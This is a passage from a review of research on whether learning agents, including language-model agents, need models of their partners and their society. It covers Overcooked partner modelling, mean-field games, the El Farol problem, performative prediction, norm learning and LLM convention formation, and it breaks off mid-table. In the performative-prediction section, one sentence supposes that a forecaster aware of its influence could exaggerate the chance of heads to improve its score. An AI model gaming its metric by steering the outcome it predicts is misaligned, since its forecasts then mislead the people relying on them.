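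Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model intentions, but the probes cannot establish this because the researchers did not change the network activity to see whether the agents' behaviour changed. An agent's own plan also contains information about the other agents' goals. If the three agents always end up at different landmarks, a probe that reads only where agent 1 is heading can rule out that landmark for agent 2 and guess correctly half the time. Only accuracy well above 50 per cent would then be evidence that agent 1 represents agent 2's goal in particular.

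### Partner modelling in recurrent agents

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked what makes an agent learn about its partner. They used PPO to train agents with a recurrent network for memory in the cooking game Overcooked. They rewarded the agents only for the soup and, early on, for some steps towards making it.

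The partners had two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and differed in how quickly they did each. Some could act at almost every step, while others had to wait up to nine steps between actions. The learning agent could not see these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that set which job its partner did, so it had a reason to find out what each partner was good at.

When paired with mostly new partners, agents that had trained with many partners made more soup than agents that had trained with only one or agents without memory. They also tended to give each partner the job it did faster. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one with the opposite strengths, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs.

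Mon-Williams and colleagues then used probes to read the partners' speeds from the agents' memories, under three conditions:

| Training partners | Could the agent set its partner's job? | How well probes read the partner's speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes | best |
| One | Yes | in between |
| Many | No | worst |

At the start of a game, the probes did no better than chance in any condition, and they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. Surprisingly, an agent that had met the full range of partners but could not direct them retained less about their speeds than an agent that had only ever met one partner (last row). To keep track of its partners' abilities, an agent needed both experience of different partners and the ability to act on what it learned.

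The middle row is a reason for caution about probes. An agent trained with a single partner did not need to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, but the probes still recovered some information about speed from its memory. Some of this information is probably a by-product of remembering what happened in the kitchen. The first agent's memory may also contain its own decisions about who should do what, which would indirectly reveal the partner's speeds.

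The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they used the information, since they could hardly have matched jobs to partners without it. Their knowledge is also causal in a limited sense. They chose a partner's job, saw how much soup resulted, and learned which assignment worked better with which kind of partner, all without being given a model of how the partner would respond.

In a further experiment, the agents could see only their own square of the kitchen and what they were holding. Their partners prepared onions and acted at random to varying degrees. Agents trained with many partners made 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one and 1.08 for those without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as further evidence of partner modelling, but the soup counts alone cannot establish it. Training with erratic partners could produce a cautious routine that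 works with any partner, and an agent with such limited vision and no memory would have trouble keeping track of the kitchen even if it worked alone.

All of these experiments used one game and fairly simple facts about partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues left for later research testing whether transplanting one agent's memory into another makes the recipient adapt faster.

### Editing what a network believes about each agent

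The most thorough intervention so far involves a network that observes agents but does not act. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict what two simple simulated agents would do next as they reacted to each other. Each agent had a hidden internal state, so an ideal observer would keep a running estimate of both states. Probes recovered those estimates from the network almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit).

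The network stored its estimate for each agent separately, although nobody had designed it to. If one agent has three hidden states, and the other has three hidden states and two possible actions, tracking the agents separately takes 7 numbers, while tracking every combination takes up to 17. The saving grows quickly as more agents join, but it can disappear if the record of their behaviour groups different actions together.

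Ehrlich and colleagues point out that their probes gave only correlational evidence, so they also replaced the network's estimate for one agent with an estimate taken from a different sequence of events. The network's predictions then changed almost exactly as the new estimate implied they should. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between an edit with no effect and the network's normal accuracy. Control was less precise for some other pairs of simulated agents.

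*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats warnings from earlier research that the results of such edits can depend heavily on how researchers make the edit and measure its effect, and that an edit shows what contributes to behaviour in a particular set-up without explaining the whole process. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a stricter test for networks that attribute beliefs and desires to others. The researchers edit a belief or desire in the network, give the simulated agent the same belief or desire, and check whether the network's new prediction matches what the agent then does, not just whether the prediction changes.

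Ehrlich and colleagues' network never had to act, so their result does not show that agents that coordinate well rely on such estimates. Showing this would require making the same kind of edit in an agent like Mon-Williams and colleagues' cook. If researchers replaced its record of a slow server with a record of a fast one, and it promptly told its partner to serve, they would know that the agent used the record.

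### Failures with unfamiliar partners

The landmark agents show how badly a successful team can adapt. Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent together with two simple agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The trained agent only had to take the landmark that was left. In one training run, the three agents covered all the landmarks this often:

| | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
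|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| **Agent 2** | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| **Agent 3** | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The same team succeeded in 48 per cent of games with its original partners. Agent 3 succeeded more often than that when the landmark it usually chose was free, and almost always failed when it was taken. It could see where the others were going, but it had learned to head for its usual landmark regardless.

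A change in training fixed much of the problem, even though the agents still had no separate model of others and no memory. After Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the agents' roles during training, the agents did about as well with the simple partners as with each other. Training several versions of each agent, to give the others more varied partners, did not close the gap, so variety helps only if it disrupts the habits that cause the failure.

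Some independent learners cope with a new partner without such measures. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) tested agents in a task where observers spot moving targets and drones catch them. Independent PPO agents scored 125 on average with their usual teammates and 129 when an agent trained with another algorithm replaced one member of the team. Agents that had practised with teammates trained by three different algorithms scored 175 with the replacement, but scores varied so much from game to game that the difference was not statistically significant.

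LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates who keep changing as they learn already provide enough variety to prevent bad habits, which would make non-stationarity useful. Their data are too noisy to establish this. The standard deviations were over 150 points, so a real 45-point advantage for varied training could easily have gone undetected. The replacement test also left most of the team unchanged, so it was milder than giving an agent entirely new partners.

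Narrow training therefore explains at least some failures that seem to result from a missing model. It may not explain all of them, since Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents without memory did worse than those that could learn about their partner during the game. When partners look alike but have different strengths, an agent has to find out which partner it has and remember it.

### No explicit model, or no model at all

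The successes in hide-and-seek, capture the flag and StarCraft show that agents can coordinate well without an *explicit* model of others, but not that they need no model at all. An agent that passes its partner the right job, or heads for the landmark that the others are leaving free, must have some information about them somewhere in its network. The theorems on recoverable models also suggest that agents able to cope with many kinds of change will have learned such information.

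To show that a task requires no model of other agents, researchers would have to find an agent that succeeds without information about its partner, or erase that information from a successful agent and check that it still coordinates. The corridor task requires no such model if both robots follow the northbound-first rule. Mon-Williams and colleagues' results suggest that whether an agent needs a model depends on whether knowing about the partner would change what the agent should do, which is close to Koller and Milch's idea of strategic relevance.

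Explicit and implicit models also differ less than they first appear to. Ehrlich and colleagues' network developed a separate record for each agent that the researchers could read and edit, which is most of what an explicit model offers. But the researchers knew the true hidden states and could check their probes against them. With an agent trained in a less artificial setting, researchers may not know what to look for, and a model that the designer built in would be much easier to inspect. This is a reason to use explicit models for understanding agents, which was Lippi and colleagues' stated goal, even where the agents coordinate well without them.

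## Theory and simulation of large populations

Most of the evidence so far concerns models of individual partners. The other half of the 2021 claim is that agents need a model of how their society behaves as a whole. In a large group, this may be the only practical kind of model. If n agents have k actions each, there are kⁿ combinations of actions. For 400 warehouse robots that can each go or wait, that is 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. But if the outcome for robot A depends only on how many of the other 399 go, it has 400 cases to distinguish.

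### Responding to the crowd

A *mean-field game* replaces the other agents with their distribution, meaning the share of them in each state or taking each action. Each agent is too small to affect the distribution, so it takes the distribution as given and chooses its best response. The game is in equilibrium, or at a fixed point, when these responses together produce the same distribution that the agents are responding to.

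Suppose that each of the 400 robots can reach its destination through the corridor or by a detour. The corridor takes 5 + 10m minutes, where m is the share of robots that use it. The detours take between 3 and 23 minutes, spread evenly over that range. If all the robots expect a share m, those with detours longer than 5 + 10m minutes choose the corridor. Their share is

F(m) = (23 − 5 − 10m) / 20 = 0.9 − 0.5m.

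If the robots expect 20 per cent of them to use the corridor, 80 per cent will. Their expectation is correct only if it is 60 per cent. The corridor then takes 11 minutes, and 60 per cent of the robots have detours longer than that.

In games that unfold over time, each agent plans backwards from future rewards, given how the crowd will move, and the agents' plans in turn determine how the crowd moves.

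To play its part in this equilibrium, a robot only needs to know that the corridor takes 11 minutes, which it can learn from its own trips, as an independent learner would. It does not need to know that other robots cause the delay. An analyst who wants to calculate the equilibrium in advance needs to know how the delay grows with the number of robots in the corridor and how long the detours are.

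### Learning from the average

Research on mean-field games has mostly assumed that the planner knows how the environment works. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the mean-field idea to agents that have to learn by trial and error. Each agent estimates the value of an action from the state, the action itself and the average action of its neighbours. The method treats this value as an average of separate terms, one for each neighbour, and replaces each neighbour's action with the average action. Most of the resulting error cancels because the neighbours' deviations from the average add up to zero.

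The average action doesn't show which agent did what. If one of 400 robots breaks down in the middle of the corridor, the average hardly changes, but none of the others can get through.

Yang and colleagues prove that their method converges to a Nash equilibrium under a condition they call strong. The condition requires every situation that arises during learning to have an equilibrium that is best for everyone, or one at which an agent can only gain if the others depart from it. They found that this condition did not seem necessary for learning in practice.

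In one test, 100, 500 or 1,000 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward is highest when the numbers add up to about 445. With 100 agents, every method did well, but this was easy because random choices add up to 450 on average. With 500 or 1,000 agents, random choices add up to about 2,250 or 4,500, where the reward is practically zero and no single agent can visibly change it. Only the two mean-field methods learned to solve these versions.

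One of the methods that failed used an evaluator that took every agent's action into account. A summary of the crowd can therefore help a learner more than full information about its members. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the noise from so many agents exploring at once. But the mean-field agents also shared an evaluator during training, which may explain part of their advantage over independent learners.

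In simulated battles between armies of 64, mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field version of a different algorithm, actor-critic. The choice of learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as information about the crowd.

The mean-field agents learn how to respond to their neighbours' behaviour. They cannot predict how the neighbours would react to a new rule, so their model of society is predictive rather than causal.

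### The El Farol bar

Predicting a crowd is harder when everyone acts on the prediction. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with a problem inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go, knowing only the attendance in past weeks. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60.

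A forecast that everyone shares will prove wrong because everyone acts on it in the same way. If all 100 people expect 35 to go, they all go, and if they all expect 75, nobody does. The two robots at the charging points had the same problem, and more data would not have helped them either.

Arthur therefore gave the people in his simulation different rules for forecasting. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Some of his rules then give these forecasts:

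| Rule | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | go |
| Last week's number, mirrored around 50 | 65 | stay at home |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | stay at home |

Each person received a random set of, say, 6, 12 or 23 rules and always used the one that had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60 in every experiment. People kept switching between rules, but on average 60 per cent of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and 40 per cent predicted more.

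Arthur explains this by supposing that, for a long time, 70 per cent of the rules in use predict that more than 60 people will come. Only 30 people then come, so rules that predict about 30 become the most accurate, people switch to them, and attendance rises. Similarly, regular cycles disappear because people who notice a cycle act on it. The result depends on a reasonable variety of rules. If every rule always predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

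These people have explicit models of their society, but the models don't include why others come. Even these simple models aren't needed for attendance to average 60. If everyone ignored the past and each went with a probability of 0.6, attendance would also average 60 and would nearly always be between 50 and 70.

Attendance can also average 60 when people coordinate badly. Attendance that alternates between 20 and 100 has the same average, and people who decided at random would overcrowd the bar in slightly more than half of weeks. A rota that let in 59 people a week would guarantee them an enjoyable evening without any forecasting. Arthur expected more intelligent forecasting would not change his results much, but he did not test this.

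### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast that one institution issues to everybody can have a much larger effect than the private forecasts of the people at El Farol. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

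The usual way of coping is to retrain the model on new data, use it, collect more data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The model is trained to minimise a penalty for errors, where γ is the least that the penalty curves around its minimum and β is the limit on how fast its slope can change. If the forecast is a single number and the penalty is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. This means the outcome must move by less than the forecast does.

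Suppose a dispatcher announces each morning what share of the robots will use the corridor, and always announces the share it observed the day before. All the robots believe it. With detours of 3 to 23 minutes, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points keeps 5 per cent of the robots away, so ε is 0.5. If the detours instead take between 7 and 15 minutes, more of the robots are close to indifferent. The same change in the forecast then keeps 12.5 per cent away, and ε is 1.25. If the dispatcher starts with 50 per cent in both cases, it makes these forecasts:

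| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detours of 3 to 23 minutes** | 50% | 65% | 58% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| **Detours of 7 to 15 minutes** | 50% | 63% | 47% | 66% | 42% | 100%, 0%, 100%, … |

The first version has an equilibrium at 60 per cent and the second has one at 56 per cent. Retraining reaches the first without any model of how the robots choose, but it doesn't reach the second. Variety helps again, this time because the robots have different detours rather than different forecasts.

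A stable forecast is not always the most accurate one. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f when the forecast is f. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. But a forecast of 83 per cent raises the chance of heads to 77 per cent and has a slightly smaller squared error on average, because the outcome becomes easier to predict. A forecaster that understood its own influence could therefore improve its score by exaggerating the chance of heads. As with opponent shaping, an agent can use a causal model to influence others as well as to adapt to them.

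### Learning how strongly people react

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when the reaction to the forecast is too strong for ordinary retraining. In the simplest case, Hardt assumes the outcome is s + b × forecast, where s does not depend on the forecast and b is the strength of the reaction. With detours of 7 to 15 minutes, s is 1.25 and b is −1.25.

One remedy is to penalise large predictions, which shrinks each new forecast. If the size of the penalty is δ, the next forecast is

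(s + b × last forecast) / (1 + δ).

The forecasts settle whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a big enough penalty can stabilise them however strong the reaction is. But a stable forecast can still be badly wrong. With δ = 1, the dispatcher's forecasts settle at 38 per cent, while 77 per cent of the robots use the corridor.

Hardt also shows how to correct this by working out the strength of the reaction, b, from two rounds of retraining. Without a penalty, a forecast of 50 per cent led 62.5 per cent of the robots to use the corridor, and a forecast of 62.5 per cent led 46.9 per cent to use it. The forecast rose by 12.5 points and the outcome fell by 15.6, so b is −1.25. Then s is 0.625 + 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the forecast that comes true is 1.25/2.25, or 56 per cent. The dispatcher can announce this forecast on the third day instead of letting its forecasts swing more and more widely.

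The dispatcher has now learned a causal model of its society by intervening. The model consists of two numbers and includes nothing about individual robots or their reasons. As Hardt points out, the calculation works only if s and b stay the same. If the robots learned to distrust the dispatcher after the first day, two rounds would no longer be enough to identify their reaction.

### The Lucas critique

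In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical patterns in past data may disappear under a new policy, because people's decisions depend on the policies they expect. Economists had been using such patterns, including the relationship between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas recommended modelling things that the policy would not change, such as people's preferences, and using them to work out how people would behave. His argument is now known as the *Lucas critique*.

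Suppose engineers widen the corridor so that it takes 5 + 5m minutes, while the detours still take 3 to 23 minutes. In the log, 60 per cent of the robots use the corridor. If that share stayed the same, the trip would take 8 minutes. But a faster corridor attracts more robots, so the share rises to 72 per cent and the trip takes 8.6 minutes. An engineer who knows the lengths of the detours can predict this, because widening the corridor does not change them.

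In Pearl's terms, the log supports predictions at the level of association, but widening the corridor is an intervention. Perdomo and colleagues also treat using a predictive model as an intervention, and they assume that the same model always produces the same data. Retraining then works without knowledge of the detours, because it uses data collected after each reaction.

The critique supports the 2021 claim most strongly for those who have to predict the effect of a new rule before introducing it. It gives an ordinary robot much less reason to model society, because the robot will learn after a few trips that the corridor now takes 8.6 minutes.

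### Learning what the group punishes

Although shared expectations are self-defeating in the El Farol problem, they can be self-fulfilling elsewhere. If people punish what they think the group disapproves of, and everyone expects others to punish a certain behaviour, that behaviour will be punished. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that establish norms in this way.

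The agents can zap each other with a beam. One zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points. The agents share a record of every occasion when one could have zapped another, including what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish the agent in it. The agent gets extra reward for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty, normally twice as large, for zapping when it does not. Its policy also receives the prediction as an input.

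Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In the first, 16 agents can plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them benefit from settling on one colour, but the two halves prefer different colours, and every agent would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, and the agents have to concentrate on cleaning up one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it has done recently, and grey means it has been eating instead.

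The researchers compared these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm but had neither the classifier nor the extra rewards. They did 20 training runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to occupy more than half of the field on average, compared with a third under an even split. The group's total reward rose in both games, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The agents zapped each other about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in when they punished.

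Public information also helped. Agents in the cleaning game that could learn only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the shared record.

The ordinary agents neither knew the norm nor had a motive to enforce it, so the comparison does not show how much knowing the norm contributed. The experiments that rewarded agents for influence left a similar question open.

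### A summary of sanctions

The classifier models society, because it predicts a pattern of behaviour across the whole group. But it is closer to a summary of past sanctions than to a causal model. It predicts punishment from how a scene looks and does not represent what the punishment achieves. It also cannot distinguish disapproval from rivalry, because agents sometimes zap each other to get at a berry and these zaps are recorded as disapproval too.

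Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Their classifiers could predict who would get zapped for planting red, but could not predict that everyone would be at least as well off if the whole group switched to red.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When learning continued in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. They did not establish why, but suggest that the classifier may forget. Once punishment eliminates a behaviour, no new examples of it enter the record, so the classifier may stop predicting punishment for it, and the behaviour can return. An agent with a causal model could recognise that the behaviour had disappeared because the group punished it.

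Still, the agents earned more with this simple summary than without it. Like the fisher who keeps to a quota, they could benefit from a norm without understanding how it worked. A causal model would be more useful for choosing between norms or knowing when to keep enforcing one.

### Good rules instead of good models

If agents can benefit from rules they do not understand, it may be better to improve the rules than the agents' models. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) take this approach in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They write that engineers usually model the whole system in detail and then adjust its parts by hand, which is laborious and often produces fragile systems. They propose giving each agent an ordinary learning algorithm and designing its private reward so that agents who pursue their own rewards also achieve the group's goal. They report successes in artificial problems,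 including routing data through a network and variants of the El Farol problem.

A well-known reward of this type gives each agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. In the original corridor, an extra robot delays each of the 400m robots there by 10/400 of a minute, for a total delay of 10m minutes. If robots ignore this delay, the share using the corridor settles at 60 per cent and the average trip takes 9.4 minutes. The average would be lowest, at 8.95 minutes, if only 45 per cent used it.

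A toll worth 4.5 minutes achieves this. The corridor then takes 9.5 minutes, or the equivalent of 14 with the toll, and 45 per cent of the robots have detours longer than 14 minutes. The robots need to know only the travel times and the toll. But whoever sets the toll has to know how much delay an extra robot causes, which is a causal fact about the group. To calculate the toll in advance, they also have to know the lengths of the detours.

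The designer could instead let the toll vary with the crowd, charging 10m minutes. This requires no knowledge of the detours, but it makes the robots react twice as strongly to the dispatcher's forecasts. This raises ε from 0.5 to 1, and the forecasts can then alternate between 60 and 30 per cent forever. Good rewards can therefore remove the agents' need for a model of society, but the designer may still need one.

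### Markets with zero-intelligence traders

In markets, rules might make up for traders' lack of understanding. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both make offers and accept those of others. When the programs were barred from trading at a loss, they achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did in the same markets. Without the ban, they did worse. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of a market can partly substitute for the rationality of its traders.

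Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in 1997 that random traders find the equilibrium price only when the supply and demand curves have a suitable shape. Suppose that ten buyers each value a good at 100, and five sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 50. Buyers who understood the market would compete for the five units and drive the price up to 100. Random traders would agree on prices scattered between 50 and 100. Selling all five units would still achieve all the possible gains from trade, because each sale creates a gain of 50 whoever the buyer is. High efficiency is therefore weak evidence that a market has reached the equilibrium price, which matters if sellers use the price to decide how much to produce next.

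The ban on losses also assumes that traders know what the good is worth to them. This is reasonable if they plan to use it themselves. If they plan to resell it, its worth depends on what others will pay later, so they need to forecast the market. Many traders will then be trying to forecast each other's behaviour, as people do in the El Farol problem.

### What an agent needs to know about its society

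A single robot can treat the queue in the corridor as something it doesn't affect, because switching from its detour to the corridor lengthens everyone's trip by only 0.025 minutes. It needs to know how long the corridor takes, but it needs a forecast only if that time varies and it has to choose before it can see the queue. If a sign displays the current travel time, the robot doesn't need a model of society.

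An agent has more use for a causal model of society when its decisions change what the crowd does, as those of a dispatcher or a large bank do. Identical copies of a program can also do this together, even if each copy has very little influence. Suppose the designer of the warehouse robots tests an update that makes a robot always use the corridor. The trip takes 11 minutes when one robot has the update but 15 when all 400 have it, so testing it on one robot is as misleading as trying out compulsory university on a few workers.

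The designer can avoid this mistake without modelling each robot, by knowing how travel time depends on the number of robots in the corridor and how the robots respond to travel time. The direction of the response matters as well as its strength. If a crowd drives agents away, identical agents face the same problem as the robots at the charging points. If agents prefer to do what others do, they will agree more easily, but they may need a causal model to discover that a different norm would serve them better.

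## Studies of language-model agents

The agents in the earlier experiments began training with no knowledge of each other, so researchers could compare agents that had a model of others with agents that lacked one. This comparison is harder with agents built on large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained to predict text, including novels, records of negotiations and textbooks on game theory. These agents start with a great deal of knowledge about people and societies from that text, and researchers cannot remove it to create a control group.

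A language-model agent can describe its partner in words, which gives researchers an explicit model that anyone can read. Most of these agents adapt without changing the network's weights. The record of past rounds becomes part of the text that the network continues, so a different record leads to different choices, and clearing the record erases what the agent has learned.

Experimenters can vary whether an agent must state a model of its partner before it acts. But agents that coordinate without stating a model may still have used one.

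### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied coordination without asking agents to form explicit causal models of each other or of their society. At each step, their program picked two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. An agent could see the letters and points from its last five encounters, but not who its partners had been. Agents earned points only by matching their current partner, so they had no incentive to bring about agreement across the population.

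The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In every case, the whole population came to use one letter. All but Llama 2 did so within 15 "population rounds", a measure of time adjusted for population size. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed by this measure, and so did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

To find out how agents reached agreement, the researchers studied Llama 3.1 agents with only two letters, Q and M. An agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a successful first encounter and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failed one. If agents always followed this rule, the population would never agree, because whenever an agent using Q met one using M, both would switch and the number using each letter would stay the same. Agreement must therefore come from departures from the rule, which become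 more common as agents' records grow longer.

These departures also favoured one letter. On their first choice, agents picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Differences appeared once they had two encounters to look back on:

| The agent's first two encounters | Chance of then choosing M | Chance of then choosing Q, with the letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
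| Failed with M, then failed with Q | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Failed with Q, then succeeded with M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Succeeded with Q, then failed with Q | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Succeeded twice with M | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figures in both columns. The chance of choosing M on the third encounter, averaged over all eight histories, is 56.3 per cent. By choosing M more often, agents made it more successful for the agents they met, so the population tended to settle on it.

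The favoured letter was also harder to replace. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to convert the rest, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using.

Testing a single agent's first choice would have shown no preference and could not have predicted the convention. Predicting it requires knowing how agents respond to different histories and how those responses add up. This supports the 2021 claim, read literally, that researchers may need a model of the society to understand how it develops, although the agents did not need one to agree.

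### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may only have been repeating their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. A population of such agents might therefore reach agreement because the models learned in training that players in these games usually do.

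The objection bears on whether agents need explicit causal models to coordinate, because if knowledge of coordination games produced the convention, the experiment would show nothing about agents without that knowledge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models had described a game between two players. The instructions describe 100 rounds with one partner and don't mention a population. When the researchers asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. Advice suited to a two-player game would not produce agreement across a population, because if each pair kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters.

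The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a remembered script for the whole population, though their training data may still have helped them with individual choices. It also suggests that they formed a convention for their society while wrongly modeling it as having only two members. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers questioned models that had not yet played. During play, an agent might work out that it has several partners if its supposed partner keeps changing its habits.

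A simpler simulation, which Flint Ashery and colleagues used for comparison, provides firmer evidence that agents don't need a causal model to coordinate. Each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says a word from its list, and if the hearer's list also contains that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list. These agents are not trained on text and make no predictions, but they also settle on one shared word.

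### Asking agents to consider each other

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested the effect of asking agents to model one another. In his game, each of ten agents proposes a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's numbers, and do not know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

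Agents that all behave alike do badly when their numbers must add up to a target. If ten agents always choose the same whole number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 103. They could reach it if three chose 11 and seven chose 10.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do, so comparing it with the second isolates the effect of that instruction.

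With the instruction, more groups developed lasting differences between members, such as some agents regularly choosing higher numbers than others. The choices of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents received the instruction. Riedl takes this predictive link as a sign of stable, coordinated behaviour. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A further analysis suggested that the instruction might have improved results indirectly, by making the agents' behaviour more complementary, but this effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

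The agents may have had too little information for the instruction to help much. An agent that sees only "too high" can imagine what the others are doing but cannot check. Riedl also tried models other than GPT-4.1. Three of the more capable ones succeeded more often with personas, with or without the instruction, than with the rules alone. One of them, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly, including about what the other agents were thinking. Groups of agents running the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

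### Hypotheses that an agent has to test

An agent can do more with a model of its partner if it can check the model against what the partner does. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does this using GPT-4. It writes down hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each of them to predict the player's next move. After every encounter it updates each hypothesis's score V by

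V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis scores at least 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 rises to 0.30 after one correct prediction, then to 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 after the next three, so it needs four in a row before the agent trusts it. One mistake then lowers the score to 0.23, and the agent needs three more correct predictions before it trusts the hypothesis again. This lets the agent drop a hypothesis quickly when its partner changes strategy. Robots A and D, which averaged over everything they had seen, could not.

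Some of the hypotheses are causal, because they describe how the other player responds to the agent's moves. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, one opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. An agent that discovers this can predict how the opponent will respond to its next move. In the prisoner's dilemma, some partners began by defecting but would cooperate if the agent punished them. The agent defected until they changed and then cooperated.

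Cross and colleagues tested an agent called Hypothetical Minds in 30 scenarios across four simulated worlds. One rival agent, PlanReAct, used the same language model and the same program for carrying out plans but had no component for modelling others. In a cooking task, Hypothetical Minds beat PlanReAct and all the other rivals with every partner. Its advantage was larger with partners that did their share of the work than with those that did nothing, as one would expect if the gain came from understanding the partner.

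Hypothetical Minds could also do more reasoning than the agents it was compared with. Until it finds a good hypothesis, it calls the language model up to eight times whenever it revises its view of another player. Cross and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing components one at a time. An agent that wrote hypotheses but never scored them did worse than one that did both, so the benefit came partly from testing the hypotheses. However, they ran this comparison only in rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The result is good evidence that testing hypotheses helps an agent compete, but weaker evidence that it helps an agent coordinate.

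In the prisoner's dilemma, OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a language model, did better overall than Hypothetical Minds. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE was more efficient at collecting the objects needed in this version of the game. Hypothetical Minds often modeled its partner correctly but walked across the map for objects when there were some near where it started.

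### How deeply to think about a partner

An agent may also reason about its partner's reasoning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that this helps only if the two agents' depths of reasoning are compatible. Their simplest task is the charging-point problem again. Two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds, and both earn 5 points whenever they choose differently, for a maximum of 75 each. The researchers start each game with the agents making the same choice.

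An agent of depth 0 does not model its partner, and switches after a failure. At depth 1, an agent assumes that its partner has depth 0 and will switch, so it stays where it is. At depth 2, it assumes that its partner has depth 1 and will stay, so it switches. When agents could remember only the previous round, Llama 3.3 agents scored as follows, on average over 30 games:

| Depths of the two agents | After a failure | Points |
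|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | both switch | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | both stay | 0 |
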